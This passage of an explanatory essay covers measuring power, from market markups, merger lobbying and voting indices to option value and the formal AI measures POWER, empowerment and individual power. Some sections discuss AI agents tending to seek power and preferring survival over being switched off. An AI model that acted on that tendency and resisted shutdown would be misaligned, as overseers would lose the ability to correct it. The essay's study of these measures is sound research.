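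Reviewers of the wider evidence also disagree. *Trends in Competition in the United States* (Shapiro and Yurukoglu, 2026) finds no widespread decline in competition, while Baker and Scott Morton, in the online magazine ProMarket, defend their earlier conclusion that market power has grown for decades. Syverson, whose review predates the discovery of the missing observations, thought markups had probably risen, but by less than the largest estimates. A modest rise in markups still seems the best reading of the evidence, since even Benkard and colleagues find a small increase outside finance.

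Better data, especially on prices, could settle much of this dispute, because everyone involved accepts the same definition of a markup. De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti argue in *The hitchhiker's guide to markup estimation* that company accounts can show whether markups are rising, but that measuring their average level requires data on prices. But better data would not make market share and markups agree, because the two measures conflict in the petrol station example even when we know both exactly.

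### Do firms lobby more after they merge?

In 1914 the lawyer Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, suggested that firms with market power would also try to gain political power. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) tested this idea in *Political Power and Market Power* by studying what US firms spent on politics before and after they merged.

They begin with a model in which two firms can lobby for a rule that helps both of them, such as a tariff on foreign rivals. Competing firms lose part of the benefit to customers through lower prices, while a merged firm keeps more of it. With invented numbers, the rule might raise the two firms' combined profit from 18 to 22.2, a gain of 4.2, but raise a merged firm's from 20.25 to 25, a gain of 4.75. The merged firm should therefore be willing to spend more on lobbying. The result could reverse if the firms had been lobbying against each other,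 since a merger would end that contest.

In this model, the merged firm is like the hungry baboon. It lobbies more because it has more to gain, not because it has become more persuasive.

The data cover 1999 to 2017 and more than 15,000 firms, most of them publicly traded. Cowgill and colleagues treated firms that eventually merged as a single group from the start, and added up their spending. If two firms spent $100,000 and $50,000 before merging, the merged firm's spending counted as an increase only if it exceeded $150,000. They also adjusted for the group's total revenue.

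The first of two research designs, an event study, compared each group's spending before and after a merger, using groups without a merger at that time as a control. It also adjusted for trends in each industry and the election cycle. This design would mislead if something else that increases lobbying tended to happen at the same time as mergers.

The other, a differential exposure design, relies on mergers coming in waves that affect some industries more than others. The researchers used the industries in which each group originally earned its revenue to predict how many mergers it would have. They then estimated the effect of mergers using only the predicted number, which leaves out a firm's private reasons for merging at a particular moment. The table gives the estimated effect of one merger, with spending measured per half-year.

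| | Event study | Differential exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | +$69,000 to $74,000 | +$142,000 to $179,000 |
| Campaign contributions | +$3,900 to $4,500 | +$9,400 to $11,100 |
| Chance of having started an in-house lobbying team | +1.5 points | +6.7 to 7.3 points |

The increase in lobbying after mergers was roughly 15 to 35% of merging firms' average lobbying spending. It was larger for big firms and for mergers within one industry, as the model predicts. Trade associations also spent more after mergers. The estimates from the exposure design may be higher because it draws mainly on large firms.

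The result for campaign contributions is much weaker. All the estimates are positive, but none passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

Cowgill and colleagues also checked some other explanations. Firms might lobby to get the merger approved, but lobbying spending barely rose in the six months before it. A merged firm might face more hostile politicians, but firms did not talk more about political risk in their calls with investors. The finding that lobbying rises after mergers therefore looks fairly solid, though neither design can rule out every other cause. Cowgill and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani that found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is, so the rise after mergers doesn't mean that concentrated industries dominate lobbying.

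### What lobbying spending leaves out

Lobbying spending shows how hard a firm is trying to influence policy, but not whether policy changed. In Dahl's terms, it measures the means of a firm's power rather than the amount, which is how much the lobbying changes the chance that the firm gets the policy it wants.

Suppose one firm spends $5 million fighting a new tax, and this raises the chance that the tax fails from 0.50 to 0.52. Another firm is the largest employer in a senator's home state. Its director makes one phone call, which raises the chance from 0.50 to 0.80. On Dahl's measure, the second firm has fifteen times as much power over this decision, although it spent almost nothing.

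Lobbying spending also doesn't show how much a firm could spend if it wanted to. In the data of Cowgill and colleagues, groups of firms that merged averaged about $3 billion in revenue per half-year and spent about $334,000 of it on lobbying, or one dollar in every 9,000. Most firms in the study never lobbied. Some may have been too weak to bother, and others may already have had the policies they wanted.

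Cowgill and colleagues leave to future research which policies the extra lobbying targets and how it affects regulation. A record of which policies passed would not be enough to measure that effect, because a firm, like Dahl's chameleon, might lobby only for bills that were certain to pass. Researchers would also need to estimate what would have happened without the lobbying.

### How 2% of the votes can equal 49%

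A person's share of resources can differ from their share of power, even when we know exactly who has what and how a decision works. Suppose three shareholders own 49%, 49% and 2% of a company, and a proposal passes if the holders of more than half the shares vote for it. No shareholder can pass a proposal alone, but any two can, so the one with 2% has as much voting power as each of the others.

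The *Banzhaf index* measures voting power by counting how often each voter is decisive, meaning that a winning group would lose without that voter. The four winning groups here are the three possible pairs and all three shareholders together. In each pair, both members are decisive. When all three vote in favour, nobody is decisive, because any two would be enough. Each shareholder is decisive in two groups, so each has a third of the voting power.

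Dahl's formula also gives all three shareholders equal power if, when measuring one shareholder's power, we assume that the other two each vote by tossing a coin. If the 2% shareholder votes yes, the proposal passes unless both of the others vote no, which gives it a 3/4 chance. If the 2% shareholder votes no, it passes only if both of the others vote yes, which gives it a 1/4 chance. The 2% shareholder's power is the difference, 1/2, and the same calculation gives 1/2 for each of the large shareholders.

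If one large shareholder now buys 2% of the company from the other, the shares become 51, 47 and 2%. The largest shareholder can then pass or block anything alone, so its share of the voting power rises from a third to all of it. The 2% shareholder loses all its power, although its holding hasn't changed.

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which may be wrong. If the two 49% shareholders are sisters who always vote together, the 2% shareholder will never be decisive. Like Yeroen, the ageing chimpanzee, the 2% shareholder has power only while the two stronger parties are rivals.

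## When does having more options mean having more power?

A shareholder with a decisive vote can pass or block a proposal, and a strong baboon can feed at almost any tree it likes. Both seem powerful because of what they can choose to do, which suggests measuring power by an agent's options. Economists have tried this by calculating how much keeping a choice open is worth to someone with a particular goal, and by ranking sets of options without considering what anyone wants.

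### What a year's delay can be worth

*Option value* is the extra value, for a given goal, of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the idea famous with the example of a factory. Siddiqui (2011) works through the example in *TIØ 1* with these numbers. A firm can build the factory for $1,600, and it will produce one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will change to either $300 or $100, with equal chance, and stay there. The firm cares only about profit and discounts the future at 10% a year, so $110 next year is worth $100 today.

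At that rate, an income of $200 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth 200/0.1 = $2,000 today. The average future price is $200, so building now is worth

−1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = $600.

That looks like a good investment, but the firm could also wait a year and build only if the price rises. It would then pay $1,600 next year, which is $1,455 in today's money, for an income worth $3,000. If the price falls, it pays nothing and earns nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

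½ × (3,000 − 1,455) + ½ × 0 = $773,

and the option to wait is worth 773 − 600 = $173.

| | Price rises | Price falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $1,600 | −$400 | $600 |
| Wait and see | $1,545 | $0 | $773 |

Waiting costs the firm $55 if the price rises, because it misses a year of sales, but saves it $400 if the price falls. Pindyck stresses in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that the case for waiting depends on the factory being a sunk cost. If the firm could resell it next year for the full $1,600, it should build at once, since it could recover its money if the price fell.

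Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, had published the underlying idea in 1974, in work on environmental preservation. Suppose a government can develop a piece of land now or later, but can never restore it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, recalls that generations of analysts, himself included, simply replaced the uncertain future benefits with their averages. This ignores what the government will learn by waiting. The value of that information is

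average of (the better choice in each case) − the better of (the two choices' averages),

which is never negative. The OECD calls it "quasi-option value".

Fisher argues that this is equivalent to Dixit and Pindyck's option value. The reasoning is the same, but the numbers can differ. In the factory example, Arrow and Fisher's formula gives $227 because it compares waiting with committing today to build next year, rather than with building today. So even for a single goal, the value of an open choice depends on the alternative it is compared with.

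### One choice, many values

The value of waiting also depends on what the firm believes. Pindyck shows that waiting is better only if the chance of a price rise is below 0.88. If the firm thinks the chance is 0.9, building now is worth $1,400 and waiting $1,391, so the option to wait is worth nothing. If it thinks the chance is 0.2, building now is worth $0 and waiting $309.

Greater uncertainty can make an existing option more valuable. If the price were going to change to $350 or $50 instead, the average would still be $200 and building now would still be worth $600, but waiting would be worth $1,023. Pindyck uses this effect to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell but became harder to predict, paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them.

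The value of waiting depends even more on the owner's goal. Suppose a conservation trust owns the same site, may not sell it, and wants only to keep it as a marsh. The trust wouldn't build at either price, so being able to decide next year is worth nothing to it. A mayor who wanted the factory open as soon as possible, whatever it earned, would have no use for the delay either.

The trust, the mayor and the firm can all do the same things with the site. If power means power-to, the ability to bring about outcomes, they are equally powerful in this respect, even though the option to wait is worth $173 to one of them and nothing to the others. Option value measures how useful a power is to a particular agent, so comparing the powers themselves would require a measure that doesn't depend on the holder's goal.

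### Counting options

Economists who study freedom of choice have looked for such a measure. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking sets of options:

- Any two sets with only one option each give equal freedom.
- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they rank.

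Together, these conditions allow only one ranking, by the number of options, although each condition sounds reasonable on its own. Suppose the options are ways of getting to work. A train alone ties with a car alone, so if we add a bus to both, {train, bus} ties with {car, bus}. A bus alone ties with a bicycle alone, so if we add a car to both, {car, bus} ties with {car, bicycle}. Therefore {train, bus} ties with {car, bicycle}, although the two sets share no options. Three options beat two because {train, bus} beats {train}, and adding a bicycle to both preserves that ranking. The same steps work for sets of any size.

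Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle naive. An obvious problem is that it counts nearly identical options separately, so ten buses that differ only in colour would give a commuter more freedom than a train, a car and a bicycle. Counting also gives strange results for AI agents. A software agent that can send email and has a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word messages, but nearly all of them are gibberish.

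If we count kinds of option instead, and treat all the buses as one kind, we have to decide which differences matter, and that depends on what people want. Most commuters don't care what colour a bus is, but a film director who needs a blue one does.

Counting also ignores quality. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, adapts an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which one set contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and the other a bad, an awful and a dismal one, yet counting ranks them equal. Foster attributes this to the axiom that all single options give equal freedom. If we keep that axiom, then even with much weaker versions of the other two, the only possible rankings are counting, counting up to some maximum, and declaring all sets equal. The axiom makes sense if we know nothing that distinguishes the options, but we usually know a good deal about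 them.

A more cautious approach is the inclusion order, which ranks one position above another only if the first offers every option the second does, and more. This ranking doesn't depend on a goal, but it can't compare a position that offers only a train with one that offers only a car, because neither includes the other's option.

### Not knowing what you will want

An agent that knows exactly what it wants gains nothing from having its second-best option as well. If you are certain to order fish, a restaurant that serves only fish is as good as one that serves fish and steak. But people often prefer the longer menu. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) gives a formal account of this preference.

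Kreps considered people who choose between menus now and pick from the chosen menu later. Two conditions are enough for the result. A menu must be at least as good as any part of it, and if adding some dishes doesn't improve a menu, adding them to a longer version of that menu mustn't improve it either. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if they were unsure of their own future tastes and valued a menu A by

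V(A) = Σ (value of the best item in A, according to taste s),

where the sum runs over a list of possible tastes s.

For example, suppose you are equally likely to want fish or steak next week. If you want fish, you value fish at 10 and steak at 4. If you want steak, you value fish at 2 and steak at 8. A menu with only fish is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, and one with only steak is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 8 = 6. A menu with both is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9, because you can order whichever you turn out to want.

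The same calculation works for an outside observer who doesn't know an agent's goal. The observer can work out how well the agent could do under each possible goal and take the average. Foster explains that Arrow proposed measuring freedom this way in 1995. Turner and colleagues' measure for AI agents, POWER, likewise averages over possible reward functions, which are rules that score outcomes.

Averaging can also deal with the coloured buses. Suppose a commuter might be able to take a red bus, a blue bus or a train. For each possible preference, we score an option by how many of the three it beats or ties with, including itself. Each set of options then gets the score of its best option. The table shows each set's average score under two assumptions about the commuter's preferences. In the second, the commuter is equally likely to prefer buses or trains.

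| Options | All six orders of preference equally likely | Colour never matters |
|---|---|---|
| Red bus | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Red bus, blue bus | 2.67 | 2.50 |
| Red bus, train | 2.67 | 3.00 |

If every order of preference is equally likely, the blue bus adds as much as the train. Foster shows that under this assumption, and with this scoring rule, Arrow's measure always ranks sets by their number of options. Counting options therefore amounts to averaging over goals under the same assumption, which gives a commuter a one in three chance of ranking the train between the two buses. If we instead assume that nobody cares about colour, the blue bus adds nothing.

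Averaging over goals seems better than counting options, because it makes the assumptions about goals explicit. Someone still has to choose which goals to include, how likely each one is, and how to compare success at one with success at another. Kreps's theorem doesn't determine these choices, even for one person. A taste with a probability of ½ that values steak at 8 adds as much to the total as a taste with a probability of ¼ that values it at 16, so a person's choice of menu can't reveal which is right.

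### When more options hurt

An extra option sometimes makes an agent worse off, although all of these measures assume that it never does. One reason is that choosing takes effort. Arlegi and Dimitrov model people who value freedom of choice but also prefer easy choices, and so may want a shorter menu. Another reason is a lack of self-control. A smoker trying to quit may throw away the cigarettes in the house to avoid smoking them later. Foster gives an extreme case in which a mortal enemy picks from your menu, so adding options can only hurt you.

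Options can also hurt whoever has them by changing what others do. Suppose the firm has built its factory, and a rival is considering spending $1,600 to build another, which it could never resell. This time the price will stay at $200 if there is one factory and fall to $100 if there are two. A factory is then worth $2,200 on its own, but only $1,100 alongside another.

If the firm can't resell its factory, it will keep producing no matter what the rival does. The rival would spend $1,600 to build and earn only $1,100, a loss of $500, so it stays out, and the firm makes a profit of $600. Now suppose the firm has a contract that lets it resell its factory for $1,600 at any time. If the rival builds, the firm will do better by selling for $1,600 than by staying and earning $1,100. The rival can foresee this, so it builds, expecting to have the market to itself. The firm sells its factory and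 makes no profit, so the option to resell has cost it $600.

The usual reply is that the option hurts the firm only because the rival knows about it and reacts. If we hold the rival's decision fixed, the contract can't hurt the firm, because the firm can ignore it. If the rival builds anyway, the firm gets $1,600 with the contract and $1,100 without it. The firm would be better off still if it could publicly cancel the contract, and being able to give up an option is itself an option.

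This reply works for power-to if we take other agents' behaviour as given, but not for power-over, the ability to change what another agent does. The firm's presence keeps the rival out only if there is no contract. By Dahl's measure, gaining an option therefore reduces the firm's power over the rival from 1 to 0.

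## What do POWER and empowerment calculate?

The option to resell the factory hurt the firm only because a rival could react to it. AI researchers who measure power usually ignore such reactions by describing a single agent and treating everyone else as part of its surroundings. They calculate how much the agent could do from its current position. *POWER* is an average over possible goals, like Arrow's measure of freedom. *Empowerment*, which comes from communication theory, doesn't depend on goals. *Individual power*, the newest of the three, depends on which goals an agent would attain if it tried.

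### Describing what an agent can do

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which has five parts. The agent might be a robot in a hall that opens onto several rooms.

- The *states* are the situations the robot can be in, such as the hall or the workshop.
- The *actions* are what it can do in each state, such as going through a particular door.
- The *transition probabilities* are the chances that an action leads to each possible next state. If the workshop door jams one time in ten, heading for it leads to the workshop with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in the hall with probability 0.1.
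- The *rewards* are numbers, one for each state, for how good it is to spend one step of time there, given some goal.
- The *discount*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A state must therefore include anything about the past that still matters, such as whether the robot picked up a key. Other agents appear only in the transition probabilities, so a guard who holds the door shut one time in ten has the same effect in the model as a door that jams one time in ten.

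A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its value from a starting state s₀ is the discounted total of the rewards along the way,

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The *optimal value*, V*(s), is the highest total that any policy can achieve on average from state s.

### POWER

The final version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

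The average runs over possible reward functions R, weighted by how likely the researcher assumes each one to be.

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in the present state, because the agent is already there and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ then converts the discounted total into a reward per step. For example, if an agent will receive a reward of 0.6 at every step from the next one onwards, its discounted total is 5.4 when γ is 0.9 and 59.4 when γ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying either total by (1 − γ)/γ gives 0.6. POWER is therefore on the same scale as the rewards, and it can't exceed the average, over all the goals, of the highest reward available in any state.

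Since V* assumes perfect planning, POWER depends on the agent's position but not on its skill. A beginner and a grandmaster in the same chess position have the same POWER. Turner and colleagues also consider a version that relaxes the assumption of perfect planning.

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv began with three things that seem good to have more of: sugar around a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money in a person's bank account. They wondered whether one function could cover all three, and suggested that each brings more options and more potential influence. They also noted that strategy in Othello improved once players realised the value of having many legal moves.

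To measure empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues used Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures how much of a message gets through a noisy channel. They treated an agent's actions as the message sent and its later sensor readings as the message received. Simply counting the possible actions would not be enough, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have unpredictable results.

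The *mutual information* between two things is how much, on average, learning one tells you about the other, in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The *capacity* of a channel is the most mutual information that any way of choosing messages can produce. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to sensors:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S),

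where A is a sequence of n actions, S is what the sensors register after the last of them, I is mutual information, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each sequence.

Suppose a remote control has four buttons, but two of them select the same channel. Someone watching the screen can distinguish only three results, so one press can convey at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*, a later introduction with the same title, that empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results whenever each action has one certain result. In their example, a robot in a 100-cell maze can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. Over five steps, its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst cell, from which it can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best, from which it can reach 46.

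Empowerment, like POWER, measures what an agent could do, so the agent doesn't have to act in the way that produces the maximum. To convey 1.58 bits, a person would have to pick each of the three channels a third of the time, which people don't usually do when they watch television.

### The same rooms under both measures

Suppose the hall has k doors, and each room locks for good once the robot enters. The rooms' rewards are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The robot should go straight to the room with the highest reward, so its POWER in the hall is the average of the highest of k random numbers. That average is k/(k + 1), because k random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into k + 1 gaps of equal average length, and k of those gaps lie below the highest point. The discount doesn't affect the result, because the robot gets the same reward at every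 step after it enters the room.

The robot can bring about k distinguishable results, so its empowerment is log₂ k. The last column gives POWER under a different assumption about goals, that each room has a 10% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. POWER is then 1 − 0.9ᵏ.

| Rooms (k) | Empowerment | POWER, rewards spread evenly | POWER, rewards rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0.10 |
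| 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 2.81 bits | 0.875 | 0.52 |

The positions are in the same order in all three columns, but the gaps between them differ. Going from one room to three adds 1.3 times as much empowerment as going from three to seven, and twice as much POWER if rewards are evenly spread. If rewards are rare, going from three rooms to seven adds more POWER than going from one to three, because a robot looking for something scarce gains a lot from each extra place to look. So even if we use only POWER, how much more powerful one position is than another depends on an assumption about goals.

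### When the outcome is random

Now suppose the robot has only one action, which sends it to one of the k rooms at random. Its empowerment is zero, since it has only one message to send. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its POWER is 0.50, the same as if there were only one room. This is the average reward of a random room across goals, not half of full power. If rewards ran from 10 to 11, its POWER would be 10.5.

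Less extreme noise affects the two measures differently. Suppose there are two doors and the floor is slippery, so the robot ends up in the room it chose three times out of four and in the other room the rest of the time. The better of two rooms is worth 2/3 on average and the worse 1/3, so POWER is

¾ × ⅔ + ¼ × ⅓ = 0.58,

which is halfway between perfect control (0.67) and none (0.50). Empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.19, a loss of about four-fifths. The robot still gets its way most of the time, but its final position is now weak evidence of which door it chose.

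### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, wanted a measure of human power that an AI system could aim to preserve. They objected that empowerment has no clear connection with the ability to attain goals. Their alternative, individual power, is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over a list of possible goals g. A goal is a set of states in which it counts as attained, such as every state in which the robot is in the workshop. C(s, g) is the agent's *capability* for that goal, meaning the probability that it would attain the goal if it tried, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours goals that the agent can attain reliably.

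An agent that can attain any one of k goals with certainty has an individual power of log₂ k, the same as its empowerment. This result and the calculations below ignore the discount, as do the worked examples in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026).

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven axioms about how to combine the capabilities. The first four are:

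- The names of the goals don't matter, only how attainable they are.
- Raising any capability raises the score, without sudden jumps.
- If two positions are equally good for some goal, that goal doesn't affect which of them ranks higher.
- Adding an unreachable goal to the list changes nothing.

Together these require us to transform each capability in the same way, add up the results and then perhaps transform the total.

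The fifth axiom is a preference for reliability. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all. The first person has two goals with a capability of 1 each, and the second has four with a capability of ½ each. Adding the capabilities gives 2 for each person. Squaring them first gives totals of 2 and 1, so the first person has 1 bit of individual power and the second has none.

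The sixth axiom requires that delaying every goal equally not change how positions rank, so the transformation has to be a power function, such as the square. The seventh requires that power over unrelated matters be additive, which is where the logarithm comes from. For example, someone who can choose any of three jobs and any of seven hobbies has 21 combinations, and log₂ 21 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 7.

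The first axiom seems the hardest to accept, because it means that being able to stay alive counts for no more than being able to wear blue socks, if both are on the list. The axioms don't determine ζ. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, because being able to choose any of k outcomes then scores log₂ k, while a random draw among them scores −log₂ k. With ζ = 2, a robot whose only action sends it to one of seven rooms at random scores −2.81 bits, and a robot whose only action always sends it to the same room scores 0. Empowerment is zero for both robots and POWER is 0.50 for both. Scores can be negative only if the starting state meets none of the goals on the list, and Heitzig and Potham's main definition rules that out.

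Calculating individual power also requires a model of how the agent behaves, because what people would attain may be very different from what they could attain with perfect choices. Suppose a diner reads the menu's language badly and is eight times as likely to pick the dish they want as any other given dish. With k dishes, their chance of getting the right one is 8/(k + 7). The table uses ζ = 2.

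| Dishes | Chance of the right dish | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.94 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 7 | 0.57 | 1.19 bits | 2.81 bits |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.81 bits | 4.32 bits |

The best menu for this diner has seven dishes. Heitzig and Potham find more generally that an AI system trying to increase someone's individual power would avoid overwhelming them with options, whereas one trying to increase their empowerment would offer as many as possible. A behaviour model also lets individual power distinguish the grandmaster from the beginner, which POWER can't do if it assumes perfect planning. But someone has to supply that model, and if it is wrong, the score will be wrong too.

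### What the formulas leave open

Each measure needs several inputs that its formula doesn't provide.

| | POWER | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | how likely each reward function is | none | a list of goals |
| Time | a discount | a number of steps | a discount |
| Behaviour | perfect planning | the choices that convey most information | a model of how the agent pursues each goal |
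| Different outcomes | a division of the world into states | a choice of sensor | a division into states, and which states meet each goal |

The choice of reward functions can reverse a ranking of states by POWER. If we are certain that an agent's only goal is to be switched off, the switched-off state has the maximum POWER, although the agent can do nothing there. Turner and colleagues point this out, and respond by considering every way of shuffling which state gets which reward. Suppose only one state has any reward. If it is the switched-off state, being switched off has more POWER than being in a hall that leads to three rooms. If it is any of the three rooms, the hall has more POWER, so the hall ranks higher in three of these four versions. They prove that if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state ranks higher in at least as many versions as the second. This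 makes the order of some states fairly robust, but it doesn't fix the size of the differences. Turner and colleagues also note that some of the shuffled versions may be more likely than others in practice.

The time horizon can reverse a ranking too. Suppose a hall opens directly onto two rooms, while a corridor leads through a lobby to seven. The robot must spend one step in the lobby, which has a random reward of its own. The hall's POWER is 0.67 for any discount factor γ. The corridor's is (1 − γ) × ½ + γ × ⅞, which is 0.54 if γ is 0.1 and 0.84 if γ is 0.9. Likewise, the robot has less empowerment in the corridor than in the hall over one step (0 bits against 1), but more over two (2.81 against 1).

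A very long horizon can also make a measure useless for comparing positions. Salge and colleagues point out that, with 100 steps, the robot could reach any of the maze's 100 cells from any other. Every cell, whether a dead end or a junction, would then have the same empowerment, log₂ 100 or 6.64 bits.

Empowerment doesn't require a list of goals, but the choice of sensor, like a list of goals, affects which outcomes count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with your left or right hand. The two actions have the same result if the sensor records only which page is showing, but different results if it also records what you feel. Salge and colleagues describe a robot that can push a box around a grid. If its sensors register only its own position, the box makes no difference to its empowerment. If they also register the box's position, the robot's empowerment is higher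 near the box, although its actions have exactly the same effects on the world. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit by defining the sensor as selecting which parts of the state the agent seeks to control.

Researchers also differ on whether to count final states or whole paths. If a robot takes two steps along a line, each to the left or right, it can follow four paths but reach only three places, because left-right and right-left both return it to the start. Klyubin and colleagues' standard definition counts the three endpoints, which gives 1.58 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count the four paths, which gives 2 bits. They also let the agent choose each action based on what has happened so far, which can raise the score further when outcomes are uncertain.

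### Splitting a room into five states

All three measures can change when someone describes the same world in more detail. Suppose the hall leads to three rooms, and one of them, the workshop, contains a dial with five positions. We can treat the workshop as one state or as five, one for each dial position. The table compares three cases. Each state has an independent, evenly spread reward and counts as a separate goal, and ζ is 2. When the dial is set at random, it stays in that position permanently.

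| Description of the workshop | POWER | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, ignoring the dial | 0.75 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Five states, robot sets the dial | 0.875 | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |
| Five states, dial set at random | 0.72 | 1.58 bits | 1.14 bits |

If the robot controls the dial, the finer description raises all three scores to those of a robot with seven rooms. If chance controls the dial, the finer description leaves empowerment unchanged, because the dial's position gives no further information about what the robot chose. But it lowers POWER and individual power, because the robot can no longer be sure of reaching the particular state it might want.

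The choice of description can also change which robot is more powerful. A second robot with four empty rooms to choose from has a POWER of 0.80 and an empowerment of 2 bits. It is more powerful than the first robot if we ignore the dial, but less powerful if we include the dial and the first robot controls it.

We can avoid this with each measure. For POWER, we can give all five positions of the dial the same reward. For empowerment, we can choose a sensor that doesn't register the dial. For individual power, we can list "be in the workshop" as a single goal. All three scores then stay the same however finely we divide the workshop. But someone has to decide that the dial's position doesn't matter, as with the colours of the buses.

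In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of their work, Heitzig and Potham (2025) rejected treating each final state as a separate goal, partly because such a list would work badly when the model of the world was refined. By 2026 they were also worried about lists that people write themselves, since a list might include many versions of one goal and only one of another. They therefore suggest that, for some kinds of model, every state should automatically count as a goal. Nobody then has to choose the goals, but the score again depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

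## Do the formal measures agree with one another?

POWER, empowerment and individual power can rank two positions differently even when researchers describe the situation in the same way. The measures are most likely to agree when one position offers everything the other does, but this is rare in real choices.

### When one position offers everything another does

Suppose one hall leads to a workshop and a library, and another leads to a workshop, a library and a kitchen. Whatever its goal, a robot can do at least as well from the second hall as from the first, because it can ignore the kitchen.

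The inclusion order ranks positions only in cases like this. Tarsney allows for chance by comparing prospects instead of single options. A *prospect* is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes, such as a 90% chance of the workshop and a 10% chance of the library.

A measure is *monotone* if offering an agent more prospects never lowers its score. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, points out that monotone measures can disagree only about pairs that the inclusion order doesn't rank, where neither set of prospects contains the other. Oberman counts both POWER and empowerment as monotone. POWER is monotone because extra prospects can't reduce how well an agent could do at any goal, and so can't reduce the average over goals.

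One monotone measure can still give two situations the same value when another gives them different values. Suppose a robot walks down the east or west corridor and then enters the east or west room, where it stays. In one building each corridor leads only to the room on its own side, and in another each corridor leads to both rooms. The second building offers every route that the first does, and two more. Standard empowerment depends only on where the robot could be after a fixed number of steps, so it is 1 bit in both buildings, whether we look one step ahead or two. POWER is higher in the second building because the robot can choose the better corridor and the better room separately. If rewards are independent and evenly spread and γ is 0.5, POWER is 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses a similar example to argue for POWER over empowerment,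 but grants that a version of empowerment based on whole paths might remove the problem.

Adding options can reduce individual power. The diner who read the menu's language badly had less individual power with twenty dishes than with seven, even if the longer menu included all seven. Added options are certain not to reduce individual power only if the agent can ignore the ones it doesn't need.

### Why real choices rarely look like this

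Tarsney shows that the inclusion order also helps predict what agents will choose. Suppose all we know about an agent's goals is that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. We then have no reason to think it favours one outcome over another, and we can't rule out any pattern of preferences. The agent is therefore more likely to choose a position that offers more prospects than one that offers fewer. In the example of the two halls, a third of robots like the kitchen best and choose the second hall. The rest don't care which hall they are in, so if they toss a coin, two thirds of all robots will choose the second hall.

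Some important choices come close to this pattern. An agent that survives can usually get roughly the same results as being destroyed by doing nothing, and it usually has other options too. An agent that receives free information can ignore it. But information usually takes time or money to get, and Tarsney thinks real agents will rarely, if ever, face options that the inclusion order can rank, since most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. In Oberman's example, a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel can each do things the other can't.

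Even a short delay can make two positions impossible to rank. Suppose a robot can go straight to a hall with two rooms, or go first to a lounge, where it can either stay or continue to the hall. If only the robot's final location matters, the lounge offers everything the hall does, plus the option to stay. If arrival time also matters, neither position offers everything the other does, because the robot reaches the rooms sooner by going straight to the hall.

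For a very patient robot, POWER is 3/4 in the lounge and 2/3 in the hall. Yet going to the lounge is the better move for only a third of goals, those for which the lounge is the best place to end up. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses an example with the same numbers to show that the best move isn't always the one that leads to the most POWER.

### The veto and the request

Tarsney also proves, in Proposition 5, that no ranking can both cover every pair of positions and predict which position agents with unknown goals would choose. The proof uses only two positions and three outcomes.

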